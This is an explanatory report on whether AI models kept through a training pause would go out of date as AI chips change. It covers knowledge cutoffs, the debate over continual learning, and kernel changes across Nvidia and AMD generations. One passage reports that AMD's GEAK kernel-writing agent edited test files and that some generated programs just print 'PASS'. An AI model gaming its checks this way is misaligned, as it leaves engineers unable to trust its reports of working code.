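# Whether AI models kept through a training pause would go out of date as hardware changes

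## What a retained model knows about training AI, and where that knowledge stops

A training pause is an agreed or imposed halt to training AI models more capable than any that already exist. It might last months or decades. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the aim as preventing training runs above a critical amount of computation, a rule that would leave existing models in place. A retained model is one that predates the pause and remains available during or after it. Such models contain much of the engineering knowledge needed to restart training, but only up to the date their training data end, and chips and software may keep changing after that. How useful the models would be to anyone restarting several years later depends on how fast that knowledge goes out of date.

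The people who draft pause proposals mostly expect old models to be kept, though governments could in principle order them deleted. The treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) limits further training of models that predate it, which suggests that people would still be allowed to have them. According to Buteau's summary in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, existing systems keep serving customers and doing safety work in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox describe the AIs in that scenario as working at the level of top human experts and doubling in number once or twice a year.

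This matters for breakout time, the time a party that abandons a pause would need to reach or pass the frozen frontier. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses a formal model to argue that as computing power accumulates during a pause, a secret advance would reach the frontier sooner and leave the other side less time to respond. Someone would still have to get the training software running correctly and fast on the accumulated chips, and a retained model that knows how would save its owner time. A model that knows only the chips of ten years ago would presumably save less. The same applies to a lawful restart after the pause ends.

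### The layers of a training run

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts its training data well. Training a frontier model uses tens of thousands of synchronized accelerators (chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) for weeks or months.

No single chip can hold a trillion-weight model during training. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or some 16 terabytes in total, and current accelerators have at most a few hundred gigabytes each. Engineers therefore split the work across chips by giving each group of chips different data, cutting individual matrices into slices, or placing successive parts of the model on successive chips. Large runs combine these methods, and engineers choose the mix mostly by arithmetic with memory sizes and link speeds. Anyone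 who understands that arithmetic can redo it for a new chip from the data sheet, so a retained model's knowledge of it should last well.

Programmers express the plan in a framework, a library that handles the calculus and bookkeeping of training. The developer Anthropic lists PyTorch and JAX for its Claude 4 models, along with Triton, a language for writing lower-level code. Knowing a framework means knowing its conventions, such as what its functions are called, what arguments they take, and which version removed them. Nobody can work these out from first principles, and the maintainers keep changing them.

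Under the framework sit the kernels, small programs that each run one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator. Writing a correct kernel is the easier part. A fast one depends on the sizes of the chip's internal memories, the shapes of matrix its arithmetic units accept, and tricks for keeping data flowing while those units are busy, and much of this differs from one chip to the next. The usual yardstick is utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a program achieves. A run that needs $C$ operations, on $n$ chips with peak speed $p$ and utilisation $u$, takes

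$$T = \frac{C}{n\,p\,u}$$

seconds. With $10^{26}$ operations and 100,000 chips that peak at $10^{15}$ operations a second, that comes to 29 days at 40% utilisation and 58 days at 20%.

The interconnect, the links and switches that carry data between accelerators, can cancel out the speed gained from good kernels. Chips must combine their results at every training step, so one slow link can leave thousands of them waiting. Some knowledge of how to manage the interconnect is general, such as how to overlap communication with arithmetic, but some applies only to the wiring of one data center.

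In a cluster of tens of thousands of chips, something fails every few hours, and staff have to notice the failure, isolate the faulty part and restart from a saved copy of the weights. The harder cases are a chip that returns wrong numbers with no error message, or a training run whose error rises for no visible reason. Engineers learn to deal with these from logs and from each other, and companies publish little of what they learn. Public text covers PyTorch in much more detail than it covers keeping a cluster running for months.

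### How the knowledge gets in, and why it stays put

A language model acquires its knowledge in pretraining. The training program feeds it text in fragments called tokens and adjusts the weights so that each actual next token becomes more probable. The model learns from manuals, source code, forum answers and papers on chip design, and it learns more thoroughly what many texts repeat. Anthropic (2026) lists the training data for Claude Opus 5.5 as public online material, public and private datasets, user data and synthetic data from other models. The private datasets could matter a lot, because a retained model trained on a laboratory's own code and incident reports would be familiar with repair work that nobody publishes. Anthropic's list is too general to show whether the company trains on such material.

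A model's weights stay fixed after release. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer, gives two reasons. Training a network on new material overwrites what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and users could sabotage a model that changed with every conversation. Users can still freely change the context, the text that people and programs supply to the model while it works. An older Google model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, accepted two million tokens of context, which Transformer estimates is about 25 novels, so a chip's manual would easily fit. But the context is lost when the job ends unless someone saves it and supplies it again, and a manual is a poor substitute for the thousands of worked examples and bug reports that pretraining compresses into the weights.

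### Stated and effective cutoffs

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its training data end. Its effective cutoff for a particular subject, the date up to which it knows that subject well, is often earlier.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, showed how to measure it. They took about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia pages, in monthly versions from April 2016 to April 2023, and computed the perplexity of each version under a range of open models. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token,

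$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big),$$

so a low value means that the model predicts the text well. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

RedPajama's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model most closely matched the pages as they stood in mid-2019. FalconRW's developers had excluded Wikipedia's own site, but other sites had copied its pages, so the model still matched Wikipedia as it stood around January 2020, three years before its data ended. Pythia and two similar models matched their stated Wikipedia date of March 2020. Model size made no difference to the date.

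Because the training data were public, Cheng and colleagues could search them for the cause. Common Crawl, the web archive that most open datasets rely on, keeps collecting old pages, and over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. The filters that remove duplicates also miss pages that differ by a few spaces or citation numbers, so many copies of an outdated page can survive alongside a single copy of the new one. Pythia provided a rough test of how repeated copies affect a model. Its dataset deliberately included the March 2020 Wikipedia three times, and a version of Pythia trained without the repeats no longer matched that date sharply; its closest match moved to an earlier date. Marone told Ai2, in *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), that the team ran the same test on some closed models but could not verify those results, so the firm evidence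 covers small, open models that are now old.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, treat the gap as an error of the perplexity method. Their own probe gives a model the words "In 1987 there", for one year after another, and finds the first year at which "is" or "will" becomes likelier than "was". Over 13 open models it landed within 0.85 years of the end of the training data on average, against 2.71 years for perplexity, which in the worst case missed by more than five. For finding where the data end, verb tense is clearly the better tool. That does not dissolve the gap, because Cheng and colleagues had counted the documents and the old versions really did outnumber the new. Anyone relying on a retained model needs to know which version of a manual dominates in its weights, and the last date in the data does not settle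 that.

Commercial models show a milder version of the same thing. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked several dozen models 1,713 dated news questions, scored the answers from 0 to 2, and looked for sudden drops. Grok 4's scores stayed steady until its stated cutoff of November 2024. Claude Sonnet 4, with a stated cutoff of January 2025, averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. *LLMLagBench* suggests that such intermediate drops reflect separate stages of training. But models from nine developers drop in February 2023, so a change in the web or in the questions seems at least as likely. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives two dates for each model, one for where the training data ends and one for how far its knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these were July 2025 and January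 2025. For Anthropic's models of spring 2026, the listed gaps were zero to five months. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that knowledge also sometimes runs a few months past the stated date.

Even without stale copies, training data would cover the last months before a cutoff sparsely, because much of the writing about them appears later. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) extracted over 100 million facts from GPT-4.1, whose stated cutoff is June 2024, and found that the number of deaths recorded for 2024 dropped steeply towards the middle of the year. *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes the term "temporal inertia" for the delay before the web reflects a change. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained models on monthly web crawls in sequence, from 2013 to 2024, and found that knowledge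 of a given month's Wikipedia often peaked only when training reached crawls from years later. Similarly, a software library released two months before a cutoff has release notes and perhaps a tutorial by then, but people post questions and answers about crashes later.

Models' knowledge also goes out of date faster for some software than for others. In one of the training set-ups that Li and colleagues tried, models did as well on PyTorch documentation from their own period as a reference model with data up to July 2024, but on later documentation their perplexity was about 19% higher than the reference model's. For NumPy, a much older numerical library, the difference was about 7% for both periods. Frontier training relies on software that changes quickly. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that models writing code consistently favour established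 libraries over fast-rising ones, which adds to the lag. A model may also have information about a rarely mentioned tool in its weights but fail to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that models store rare facts nearly as often as popular ones but recall them far less readily.

### Three ways of being out of date

A retained model may lack a fact. For example, if it has never seen a new chip's instruction set, it cannot write code for that chip unaided. This is the easiest kind of gap to fix. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested two models on 115 questions about law newer than their training cutoffs. From weights alone, they scored between 0.08 and 0.21 on legal reasoning and on applying the right version of a statute. With passages retrieved from a curated collection of laws, scores on all measures rose to between 0.78 and 0.88. With open web search, they reached only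 0.25 to 0.67, so it matters a good deal whether someone has curated the documents.

A model may instead hold a fact that is no longer true and give a fluent but wrong answer. This happens even when the training data include the correction. Vietnam cut its provinces from 63 to 34 in July 2025, and *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) found that at least 20 of 67 models knew of the reform. Asked plainly about an old address, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Adding a date to the question raised that to as much as 100%, but putting today's date in the standing instructions did little for most models that answered without step-by-step reasoning. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) studied changes of office-holder in four small models and found the same conflict between old and new facts in only 4 to 10% of the changes a model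 could recall. A date in the prompt recovered the newer name in 61 to 81% of those cases. The Vietnamese figures may be so much worse because old addresses appear in decades of text. An engineering equivalent would be a model that tunes a kernel to the memory size of last generation's chip, so that the program runs slowly but nothing flags the mistake.

A model may also not know that anything has changed, and so have no reason to look anything up. Telling it the date has limited effect. When van Adrichem and colleagues put a date in the instructions, the models they tested stated the intended year 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by their verb tenses shifted to match in only 1.7% of cases. Models also differ widely in how often they decline to answer. Pęzik and colleagues report that, on events after the last detected drop, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of questions and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B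 only 32%.

A pause makes this last kind of ignorance a bigger problem. In the Vietnamese and office-holder tests, the newer fact was already in the weights, and including a date in the question was enough to retrieve it. The weights contain nothing about a chip designed after the cutoff, so a date can at most prompt the model to consult the documentation, if someone has supplied it.

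## Three views of how much new hardware limits a retained model

A chip's documentation can supply facts a model lacks, but bring-up (getting software to run correctly and fast on hardware new to the team) takes more than facts. People disagree about how much more. Their arguments were mostly about whether AI can replace office workers or whether AI-written software will weaken Nvidia's hold on the chip market, and almost none of them had a training pause in mind. This section combines their arguments into three positions on staleness, the loss of usefulness as a model's knowledge goes out of date.

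### Staleness as a real limit

1. A model's weights are fixed, so it gains no lasting skill from working on a new chip. Written notes preserve only part of what it found out.
2. Each generation of chips makes some of the knowledge in the weights inapplicable, and over a long pause the losses add up.
3. The obsolete knowledge stays in the weights and pulls the model towards methods that no longer suit the hardware.
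4. Frontier training on new hardware depends heavily on experience with that hardware, and people write down little of it.
5. So a retained model becomes less useful with every generation, and after enough of them somebody has to build up much of the experience again.

Dwarkesh Patel is the best-known defender of the first premise. In a June 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast, he called the lack of continual learning, meaning learning after a model's release, a "huge huge problem". Users can keep rewriting a model's instructions, but in Patel's experience this comes nowhere close to how much a human employee improves. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and giving the next pupil written notes.

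Patel also considers the case closest to a pause, in which AI progress stops. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that AI would still automate white-collar jobs within about five years, because companies could collect enough data on each task. Patel expects less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear. He thinks models would do many of the subtasks passably but would never build up the background knowledge that makes an employee worth keeping.

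Patel extended the point in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). Developers were paying outside companies to build environments where models practice using a web browser or Excel, whereas people, he argued, don't need special practice for every piece of software they might one day use. If models do need it, a retained model would struggle with new hardware, since nobody can build a practice environment for a chip that does not exist yet. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If Sutskever is right, a model that has worked with several generations of accelerators might still do badly on the next.

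The chip industry provides evidence for the second premise. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) reports that the MI455X, AMD's accelerator for 2026, has a completely different instruction set (the list of operations that the hardware accepts) from its predecessor, the MI355X, so AMD needs separate kernels for the two chips and has to test both. Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026) reports that AMD also plans a new rack-sized system every year. At that pace, a ten-year pause would span ten generations. But a new generation doesn't always bring an unfamiliar instruction set. Nvidia's Rubin chips have one very similar to that of their predecessor, Blackwell, and Shan and colleagues describe the MI455X's as a clone of the one in Hopper, an older Nvidia design. A chip's instruction set can therefore be completely different from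 that of its maker's previous chip and still resemble what a model has learned from training on a lot of Nvidia code.

Evidence from AMD also gives the fourth premise some support. The company's library for moving data between machines had an ambitious plan for the second half of 2026, and Shan and colleagues found that the same five or six engineers were responsible for all of it. When so few people know a system, much of what they know probably never gets documented.

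None of these people has made the whole argument. Patel and Sutskever were discussing general AI, and Shan and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion about AI and chip software. The third premise comes from the tests with old addresses and office-holders, which did not involve hardware.

Patel expects text summaries to work poorly as memory outside software engineering, but he concedes that software engineering itself is "very text-based", and kernel writing is software engineering. He does give one example of the problem within the field. The coding tool Claude Code often undoes a hard-won optimisation after compressing the session into a summary that omits the reason for the change. A team can avoid most of this problem by recording the reason next to the code, as careful programmers already do for each other.

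### Whether models learn on the job

*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) reports that Cursor, a company that makes coding assistants, was updating its Tab model several times a day in late 2025. Apart from such narrow exceptions, nobody in this debate denies that current models lack continual learning. Participants disagree about how much this limitation matters and how long it will last.

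Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel's first essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. He agreed with much of it but thought Patel had mistaken a difference of degree for a difference of kind. Greenblatt argued that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, could do the same. He thought it currently works less well because models judge their own results less reliably than people do when they are also being trained to score well, and because they learn less from each attempt. He expected both to improve.

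For chip work the first of those handicaps should be smaller than usual, because a program can time a kernel and compare its output with that of a trusted version. Some of it will remain, though. AMD's engineers had to make GEAK, their kernel-writing agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps), discard its own edits to the test files. Shan and colleagues describe a companion tool that catches programs that just print "PASS". They found it harder to trust a kernel's reported speed than to write the kernel.

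Others think that the problem will shrink or matters less than Patel believes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, according to Transformer. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects that larger systems of the existing kind will become indistinguishable from people in this respect. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a long reply to Patel, that models stuck near current levels without continual learning would still transform the economy. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, is more sceptical. He told Transformer that a model learning as people do would have to gather its own training data from new experience, work out what problem it faces,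 and absorb the answer without overwriting older knowledge. He did not think that the newest designs did this.

Forecasts of when models will learn as people do vary by several years. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that they would do so by 2032 for any white-collar job. In December he expected laboratories to release early versions of this ability within a year, but wrote that reaching the human level might take "another 5 to 10 years of further progress". One co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI development, gave even odds by the end of 2028, reasoning that AI programmers would speed up the research.

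These dates matter less under a pause, because a model whose weights date from 2027 can't use a method that arrives in 2028 or 2032 unless the rules let developers add it afterwards. The *AI 2027* forecast also relies on AI research speeding up, and a pause would remove the ever larger training runs that would ordinarily make use of that faster research. Assessments of a retained model should therefore focus on what it can do with its existing weights.

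One of Patel's readers proposed a useful test of whether practice in many different environments teaches a model how to learn. If it does, models with more such practice should pick up new tasks faster after release, without further training. A retained model could then be good at working with chips that nobody had designed when its training ended. If models with more practice don't pick up new tasks faster, Patel's complaint about rehearsal fully applies.

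### Staleness as a minor cost

1. Most of the skill in bring-up is general. It consists of reading manuals and code, measuring, guessing at the cause of a problem and trying a fix.
2. Manuals, source code, compilers (which translate programs into a chip's instructions) and profilers (which show where a program spends its time) can supply what is specific to a new chip.
3. The hardware gives quick feedback, since a kernel either produces the right numbers or does not, and a clock shows how fast it ran.
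4. Many copies of a model can work at once and keep trying for days, which makes up for some of the knowledge they lack.
5. So unfamiliar hardware delays a restart by days or weeks, a small part of the time that the restart would take anyway.

The best-known anecdote for this view comes from Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, who spoke at AMD's conference in July 2026. In the transcript of *Advancing AI 2026* (2026), he says that the company expected a long effort when it began to evaluate AMD's MI355X. One engineer connected the machine to Claude, asked Claude to bring the system up, and left it running over a weekend. During that time, the performance of Anthropic's leading model on the machine kept rising. Brown credited AMD's open platform, saying that "anyone like human or AI can now build real models" on it. According to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview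 cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, Anthropic has since claimed that the time needed for one part of such work fell from as much as 12 months to about three days.

Both accounts come from people with a commercial interest. Brown was speaking at an AMD event in the week that AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and the three-day figure comes from Anthropic's presentations to investors before its share sale, as Sina's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026) reports. Brown also wasn't discussing whether models go out of date. The MI355X was AMD's previous generation by then, so Claude's training data may have included its documentation.

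Shan and colleagues, who analyse the chip industry for SemiAnalysis, had less reason to flatter AMD, which they once gave no chance of catching up with Nvidia. They use agents to get new AI models running on various chips on the day of release. An agent fetches the published settings, runs the model, and traces any crash to its cause in the serving software. It often produces a working fix after a few tries and some guidance from staff. The analysts write that a team of two or three engineers could not have worked at that pace three to six months earlier. They attribute the results less to the agents' intelligence than to their "pure 'grit'" and the ability to run many attempts at once. They conclude that agents weaken the "CUDA moat", the advantage Nvidia gets from the large body of software written for CUDA, its programming platform.

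That is good evidence for the premise about persistence but weaker evidence for the conclusion about new hardware, because the analysts were mostly fitting new AI models to chips that people had used for a year or more. An agent would have fewer examples of working code to draw on for a chip released after its training.

The premise about manuals holds better for some chips than for others. Shan and colleagues think that AMD is well placed for AI-written software because its compiler and most of its kernels are open source, so an agent can read them. AMD encourages this use through its ROCm.ai platform, which packages instructions and tools for coding agents and, according to AMD, enables them to understand its hardware and software "natively". A retained model would have much less to read if a chip maker kept its compiler secret or sold only to customers who signed confidentiality agreements.

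Testing needs hardware too. AMD's own engineers complained of too few machines, and agents had made the shortage worse, because one engineer can run dozens of agents and each needs chips to test its code. Whoever restarts frontier training will own plenty of chips. Testing is harder before then, for a team that wants its software ready before the chips arrive or for a secret project that has to use its chips for other work.

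A more serious doubt concerns work that spans many machines. In July 2026, new kernels for the MI455X were appearing quickly, but Shan and colleagues found that no layer of AMD's software could spread the specialised parts of a large model across many of the new chips. AMD had agents available throughout. Even striking success on a single machine therefore leaves out much of what a restart requires.

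### Staleness as beside the point

1. Whoever restarts can choose the hardware. Chips from before the pause would still exist, and the retained model knows how to program them.
2. Anyone who chooses newer chips does so because they are faster or cheaper to run, and after a long pause the gain could exceed the loss from poor software.
3. A restart has to reach the frozen frontier. It does not have to get the best out of the hardware.
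4. So a retained model's ignorance of the newest chips affects the price of a restart but seldom decides how soon it succeeds.

This argument has no known defender. Its parts come from the formula for training time, from Gan's point that accumulating computing power shortens breakout time, and from chip makers' plans. The formula makes the second premise precise. Suppose that a developer runs the same computation on the same number of chips, with peak speed $p_0$ and utilisation $u_0$ on the old ones and $p_1$ and $u_1$ on the new. The new chips finish sooner whenever

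$$\frac{p_1}{p_0} > \frac{u_0}{u_1}.$$

If the new chips are eight times as fast but the model's unfamiliarity with them cuts utilisation from 40% to 10%, the run still takes half as long as before, even though most of the chips' capacity goes unused.

Software that has not been tuned for a model can make it run very slowly. AMD (2026) reported in June that the speed of its MI355X chip on a new model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek had risen more than a hundredfold in under a month, with no change to the hardware. A shortfall of that size would cancel the gains from many generations of faster chips. *Following the Bottleneck* (2026), published by the open-source project vLLM, reports that tuning raised output on the same chip from 109 tokens a second in the first working version to 342, or 3.14 times as much. Both cases concern running models for users, which stresses chips differently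 from training. The DeepSeek model was also unusually demanding, so the hundredfold figure probably lies near the extreme.

AMD's engineers closed the gap quickly, which supports this view if someone can do the same after a pause. If a retained model has to do that work, the argument depends on the view that general skill carries over. It is independent of that view only where the first working version is already good enough or where human engineers do the tuning.

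Faster chips also don't prevent wrong answers. Shan and colleagues describe a kernel for AMD chips that failed to clear a piece of memory before using it. The model running on it produced fluent text but scored zero on a standard set of school mathematics problems until AMD fixed the fault. In a training run, an error like that could ruin weeks of work before anyone noticed. If old chips remain available, these problems don't arise, because the model can already program them. That view assumes that the chips survive the pause and that inspectors have not removed them.

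### Common ground and dividing questions

On all three views, a retained model's weights will not change by themselves, and its grasp of the underlying arithmetic, such as how to divide a model among chips, should last. The shortfall, on each view, would be lost time and wasted computing power, since even a model that programs a new chip badly could probably get something to run on it. Different views could be right for different parties. A company restarting lawfully could buy whichever chips suited its models, while a secret project might have to use whatever chips it had hidden.

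Five questions divide them.

1. How much changes from one generation of hardware to the next? If most changes are new names and sizes, a manual covers them. If chip makers keep altering how a program has to organise its work, old habits become a liability.
2. How far does a model's accuracy fall on software and chips newer than its training data, and how much of the loss does documentation recover? A small loss that documents mostly repair would undercut Patel's pessimism, at least for this kind of work.
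3. Can people update a retained model during the pause, or can it adapt well enough with its weights unchanged? Permission to fine-tune (to train an existing model further on a small set of new data) would weaken the premise of fixed weights, which carries most of the case for staleness as a real limit.
4. How do human engineers compare? If experienced people also need a year to master a new system, a model that needs a year has lost nothing relative to them. Sutskever's remark implies that people would adapt faster.
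5. Which hardware would be in use at the restart? With chips from before the pause, the model's knowledge is still current. With newer ones, the outcome turns on whether they have gained more in speed than the model loses in utilisation.

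## What changes from one generation of AI chips to the next

Nvidia has released four generations of data-center accelerators since 2020: Ampere, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. AMD has released three since late 2023: the MI300X, MI355X and MI455X. Some of these changes required programmers to do little more than look up new sizes, while others replaced the instruction that every fast matrix multiplication relies on. For a retained model, the kind of change matters at least as much as the number of generations.

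### Nvidia from Ampere to Rubin

Nearly all the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, which Nvidia's chips do in dedicated circuits called Tensor Cores. Each chip has more than a hundred processors, each with its own Tensor Cores, registers and shared memory. Registers are small, very fast memory that belongs to individual threads (the separate strands of a running program), while shared memory is open to all of a processor's threads. The chip's main memory is much larger but much slower, so a fast kernel has to bring the next pieces of each matrix close to the Tensor Cores before they finish the current ones.

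*NVIDIA Tensor Core Evolution* (Dylan Patel and Chen, 2025) describes how programming matrix multiplication has changed from chip to chip. On Ampere, 32 threads carry out each multiplication together, with the inputs and results in their registers, while a separate instruction copies data from main memory to shared memory. Hopper's multiplication instruction, `wgmma`, uses 128 threads and can read its inputs directly from shared memory, but the results still go into registers. Hopper also has a copying unit, the Tensor Memory Accelerator (TMA), which a single thread can use to copy a whole block of a matrix. On Blackwell, a single thread starts the multiplication with `tcgen05.mma`, and the results go into tensor memory, a new 256-kilobyte store in each processor that programmers have to reserve, read and release explicitly.

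Moving from Hopper to Blackwell changes how a kernel is organised. In a Hopper kernel, the 128 threads that hold the results of a matrix multiplication can round or scale them immediately. In a Blackwell kernel, the results are stored in a separate tensor memory, so the programmer has to decide which threads fetch them and when.

Rubin changes much less. An August compiler patch, *Add tcgen05.mma kind::ti16 for sm_107f* (Durgadoss R, 2026), keeps Blackwell's matrix instruction for Rubin and adds number formats to it. *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell* (Mujtaba, 2026) describes an improved TMA and a new way for chips to signal each other. A Blackwell chip sends its data, waits at a memory barrier and then sets a flag, whereas a Rubin chip updates a counter. The new signaling method matters mostly to the few people who write communication libraries.

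| | Ampere (A100) | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (B200) | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix instruction | `mma` | `wgmma` | `tcgen05.mma` | `tcgen05.mma`, more formats |
| Threads that issue it | 32 | 128 | 1 | 1 |
| Data movement | asynchronous copy | TMA | TMA | improved TMA |
| Where results sit | registers | registers | tensor memory | tensor memory |
| Main new formats | 16-bit BF16 | 8-bit | 4-bit and 6-bit | variants of 4-bit |
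| Main memory | 80 GB | 80 GB | 180 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Chips on the fast interconnect | 8 | 8 | 72 | 72 |

Even recent figures for a chip can already be wrong. In July 2026, Mujtaba gave Rubin's bandwidth as 22 TB/s for memory and 3.6 TB/s for the links between chips. Nvidia's product page now lists 19.2 and 3 TB/s. Training text from that summer would have included the old figures on many more pages than the new ones, much as older copies of Wikipedia outnumbered newer ones in the data that Cheng and colleagues searched.

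The number formats probably matter most for speed. Fewer bits per number mean more arithmetic per second, and most of Nvidia's recent gains have been in the low-bit formats. According to Nvidia, a Rubin chip reaches 35 petaflops (35 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) in 4-bit training arithmetic, 17.5 at 8 bits and 4 at 16 bits. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives the 4-bit figure as 3.5 times Blackwell's, while the 16-bit figure is less than twice Blackwell's. If a retained model wrote sound 16-bit code for Rubin, because most of the training code it had read was 16-bit, it would leave almost eight-ninths of the chip's peak unused, and nothing in the output would show this. Moving to 4 bits without spoiling the training run is a hard numerical problem, though, and reading a chip manual wouldn't be enough to solve it.

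New generations of chips also drop number formats. Nvidia's Turing chips of 2018 had 4-bit integer arithmetic, but according to Patel and Chen, methods of running language models took about four years to make good use of it. By then Nvidia had left it out of Hopper's `wgmma` matrix instructions.

Patel and Chen say their article tries to write down "tribal knowledge", and that Nvidia hides the details of its chips' lowest-level instruction set from competitors. This gives some support to the view that much of this expertise is never written down. But their article appeared in June 2025, within months of Blackwell chips becoming available in quantity, and a retained model could read a similar article about a later chip if somebody writes one.

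### AMD from the MI300X to the MI455X

AMD's MI355X, released in 2025, differs from its predecessor mostly in the sizes of its parts. Tom's Hardware's *ISSCC 2026* reports that AMD cut the processors on each compute die from 38 to 32, doubled the 8-bit arithmetic that each one does per clock cycle, and enlarged the local memory beside it from 64 to 160 kilobytes. An AMD engineer, Ramasamy Adaikkalavan, explained that a matrix is easier to divide evenly among 32 processors because 32 is a power of two. A kernel that splits its work for 38 processors still runs on the new chip, but some processors will sit idle at the end of each round, and changing one constant in the kernel removes much of that idle time.

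| | MI300X | MI355X | MI455X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit arithmetic | none | 10.1 petaflops | 40.26 petaflops |
| Threads that run in step | 64 | 64 | 32 |
| Local memory | 64 KB per unit | 160 KB per unit | 384 KB per pair |
| Main memory | 192 GB | 288 GB | 432 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 5.3 TB/s | 8.0 TB/s | 23.3 TB/s |
| Bandwidth between chips | 0.9 TB/s | 1.07 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s |
| Chips on the fast interconnect | 8 | 8 | 72 |

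The step to the MI455X changes much more. Earlier AMD accelerators ran threads in groups of 64, and xpu.pub's *Ain't Too Proud* reports that the MI455X runs them in groups of 32. Code that assumes groups of 64 can give wrong results, for instance when it adds up one value from each thread in a group. AMD also removed two layers of cache, gave each set of four compute dies a shared 96-megabyte cache, and added a unit that moves blocks of matrices while the processors calculate. A version of Ethernet replaces AMD's own links between chips. The new system, Helios, joins 72 chips, and Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* calls it the largest AMD has built.

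Shan and colleagues called the MI455X's instruction set a clone of Hopper's, and most of the other changes also bring AMD closer to Nvidia. Threads now run in groups of 32, as Nvidia's already did, the new data mover resembles Nvidia's TMA, and the new system joins as many chips as Nvidia's. A retained model would still have to recognize the resemblance and not treat the chip like earlier AMD ones.

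Nvidia's moves from Ampere to Hopper and from Hopper to Blackwell, and AMD's move to the MI455X, each required reorganising kernels. Rubin and the MI355X required much less change. Five steps from two companies are too few to establish a rate, but they show that a new generation can change more than names and sizes.

### A Hopper kernel on a Blackwell chip

Nvidia has long promised that old programs will run on new chips. It gives each chip a version number called its compute capability. The A100 is 8.0, Hopper is 9.0, the B200 is 10.0 and Rubin is 10.7. A compiled program can hold each kernel in two forms. One is machine code, which runs only on chips with the same number before the point and an equal or higher number after it. The other is PTX, an intermediate language that the driver translates for the installed chip when the program starts. Nvidia's *Blackwell Compatibility Guide* (2026)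 says that ordinary PTX runs on every later chip.

That promise has had exceptions since Hopper. Nvidia explains them in a post on CUDA 12.9, a 2025 version of its programming tools. Code that uses certain features must carry the suffix "a" and runs on only one compute capability. From Blackwell on, the suffix "f" marks features that work across a family of related chips. Most of the features excluded from the promise concern the Tensor Cores, which give the chips their speed.

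Take a kernel for Hopper that multiplies two 16-bit matrices, $D = AB$.

1. It divides $D$ into blocks and gives each block to one processor.
2. A single thread starts TMA copies of the matching strips of $A$ and $B$ into shared memory, a few steps ahead of the arithmetic.
3. A group of 128 threads issues `wgmma` again and again, adding each partial product to a running total. One instruction can cover 64 × 256 results, or 16,384, so every thread keeps 128 of them in registers, about half of the 255 registers it may use.
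4. When the strips run out, each thread rounds its share of the results and writes them to main memory.

The `wgmma` instruction requires the "a" suffix, according to the copy of Nvidia's CUTLASS documentation on Mintlify. So a program that contains only this version of the kernel won't start it on a Blackwell chip. Recompiling doesn't help because Blackwell lacks the instruction, though the rest of the kernel is less affected.

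| Part of the kernel | On Blackwell |
|---|---|
| Division of $D$ into blocks | Still valid, though larger blocks may now be faster |
| TMA copies into shared memory | Work after recompiling |
| Multiplication with `wgmma` | Fails; needs `tcgen05.mma` instead |
| Rounding and storing results | Needs rewriting, since results start in tensor memory |
| A spare version that uses Ampere's `mma` | Runs unchanged, below full speed |

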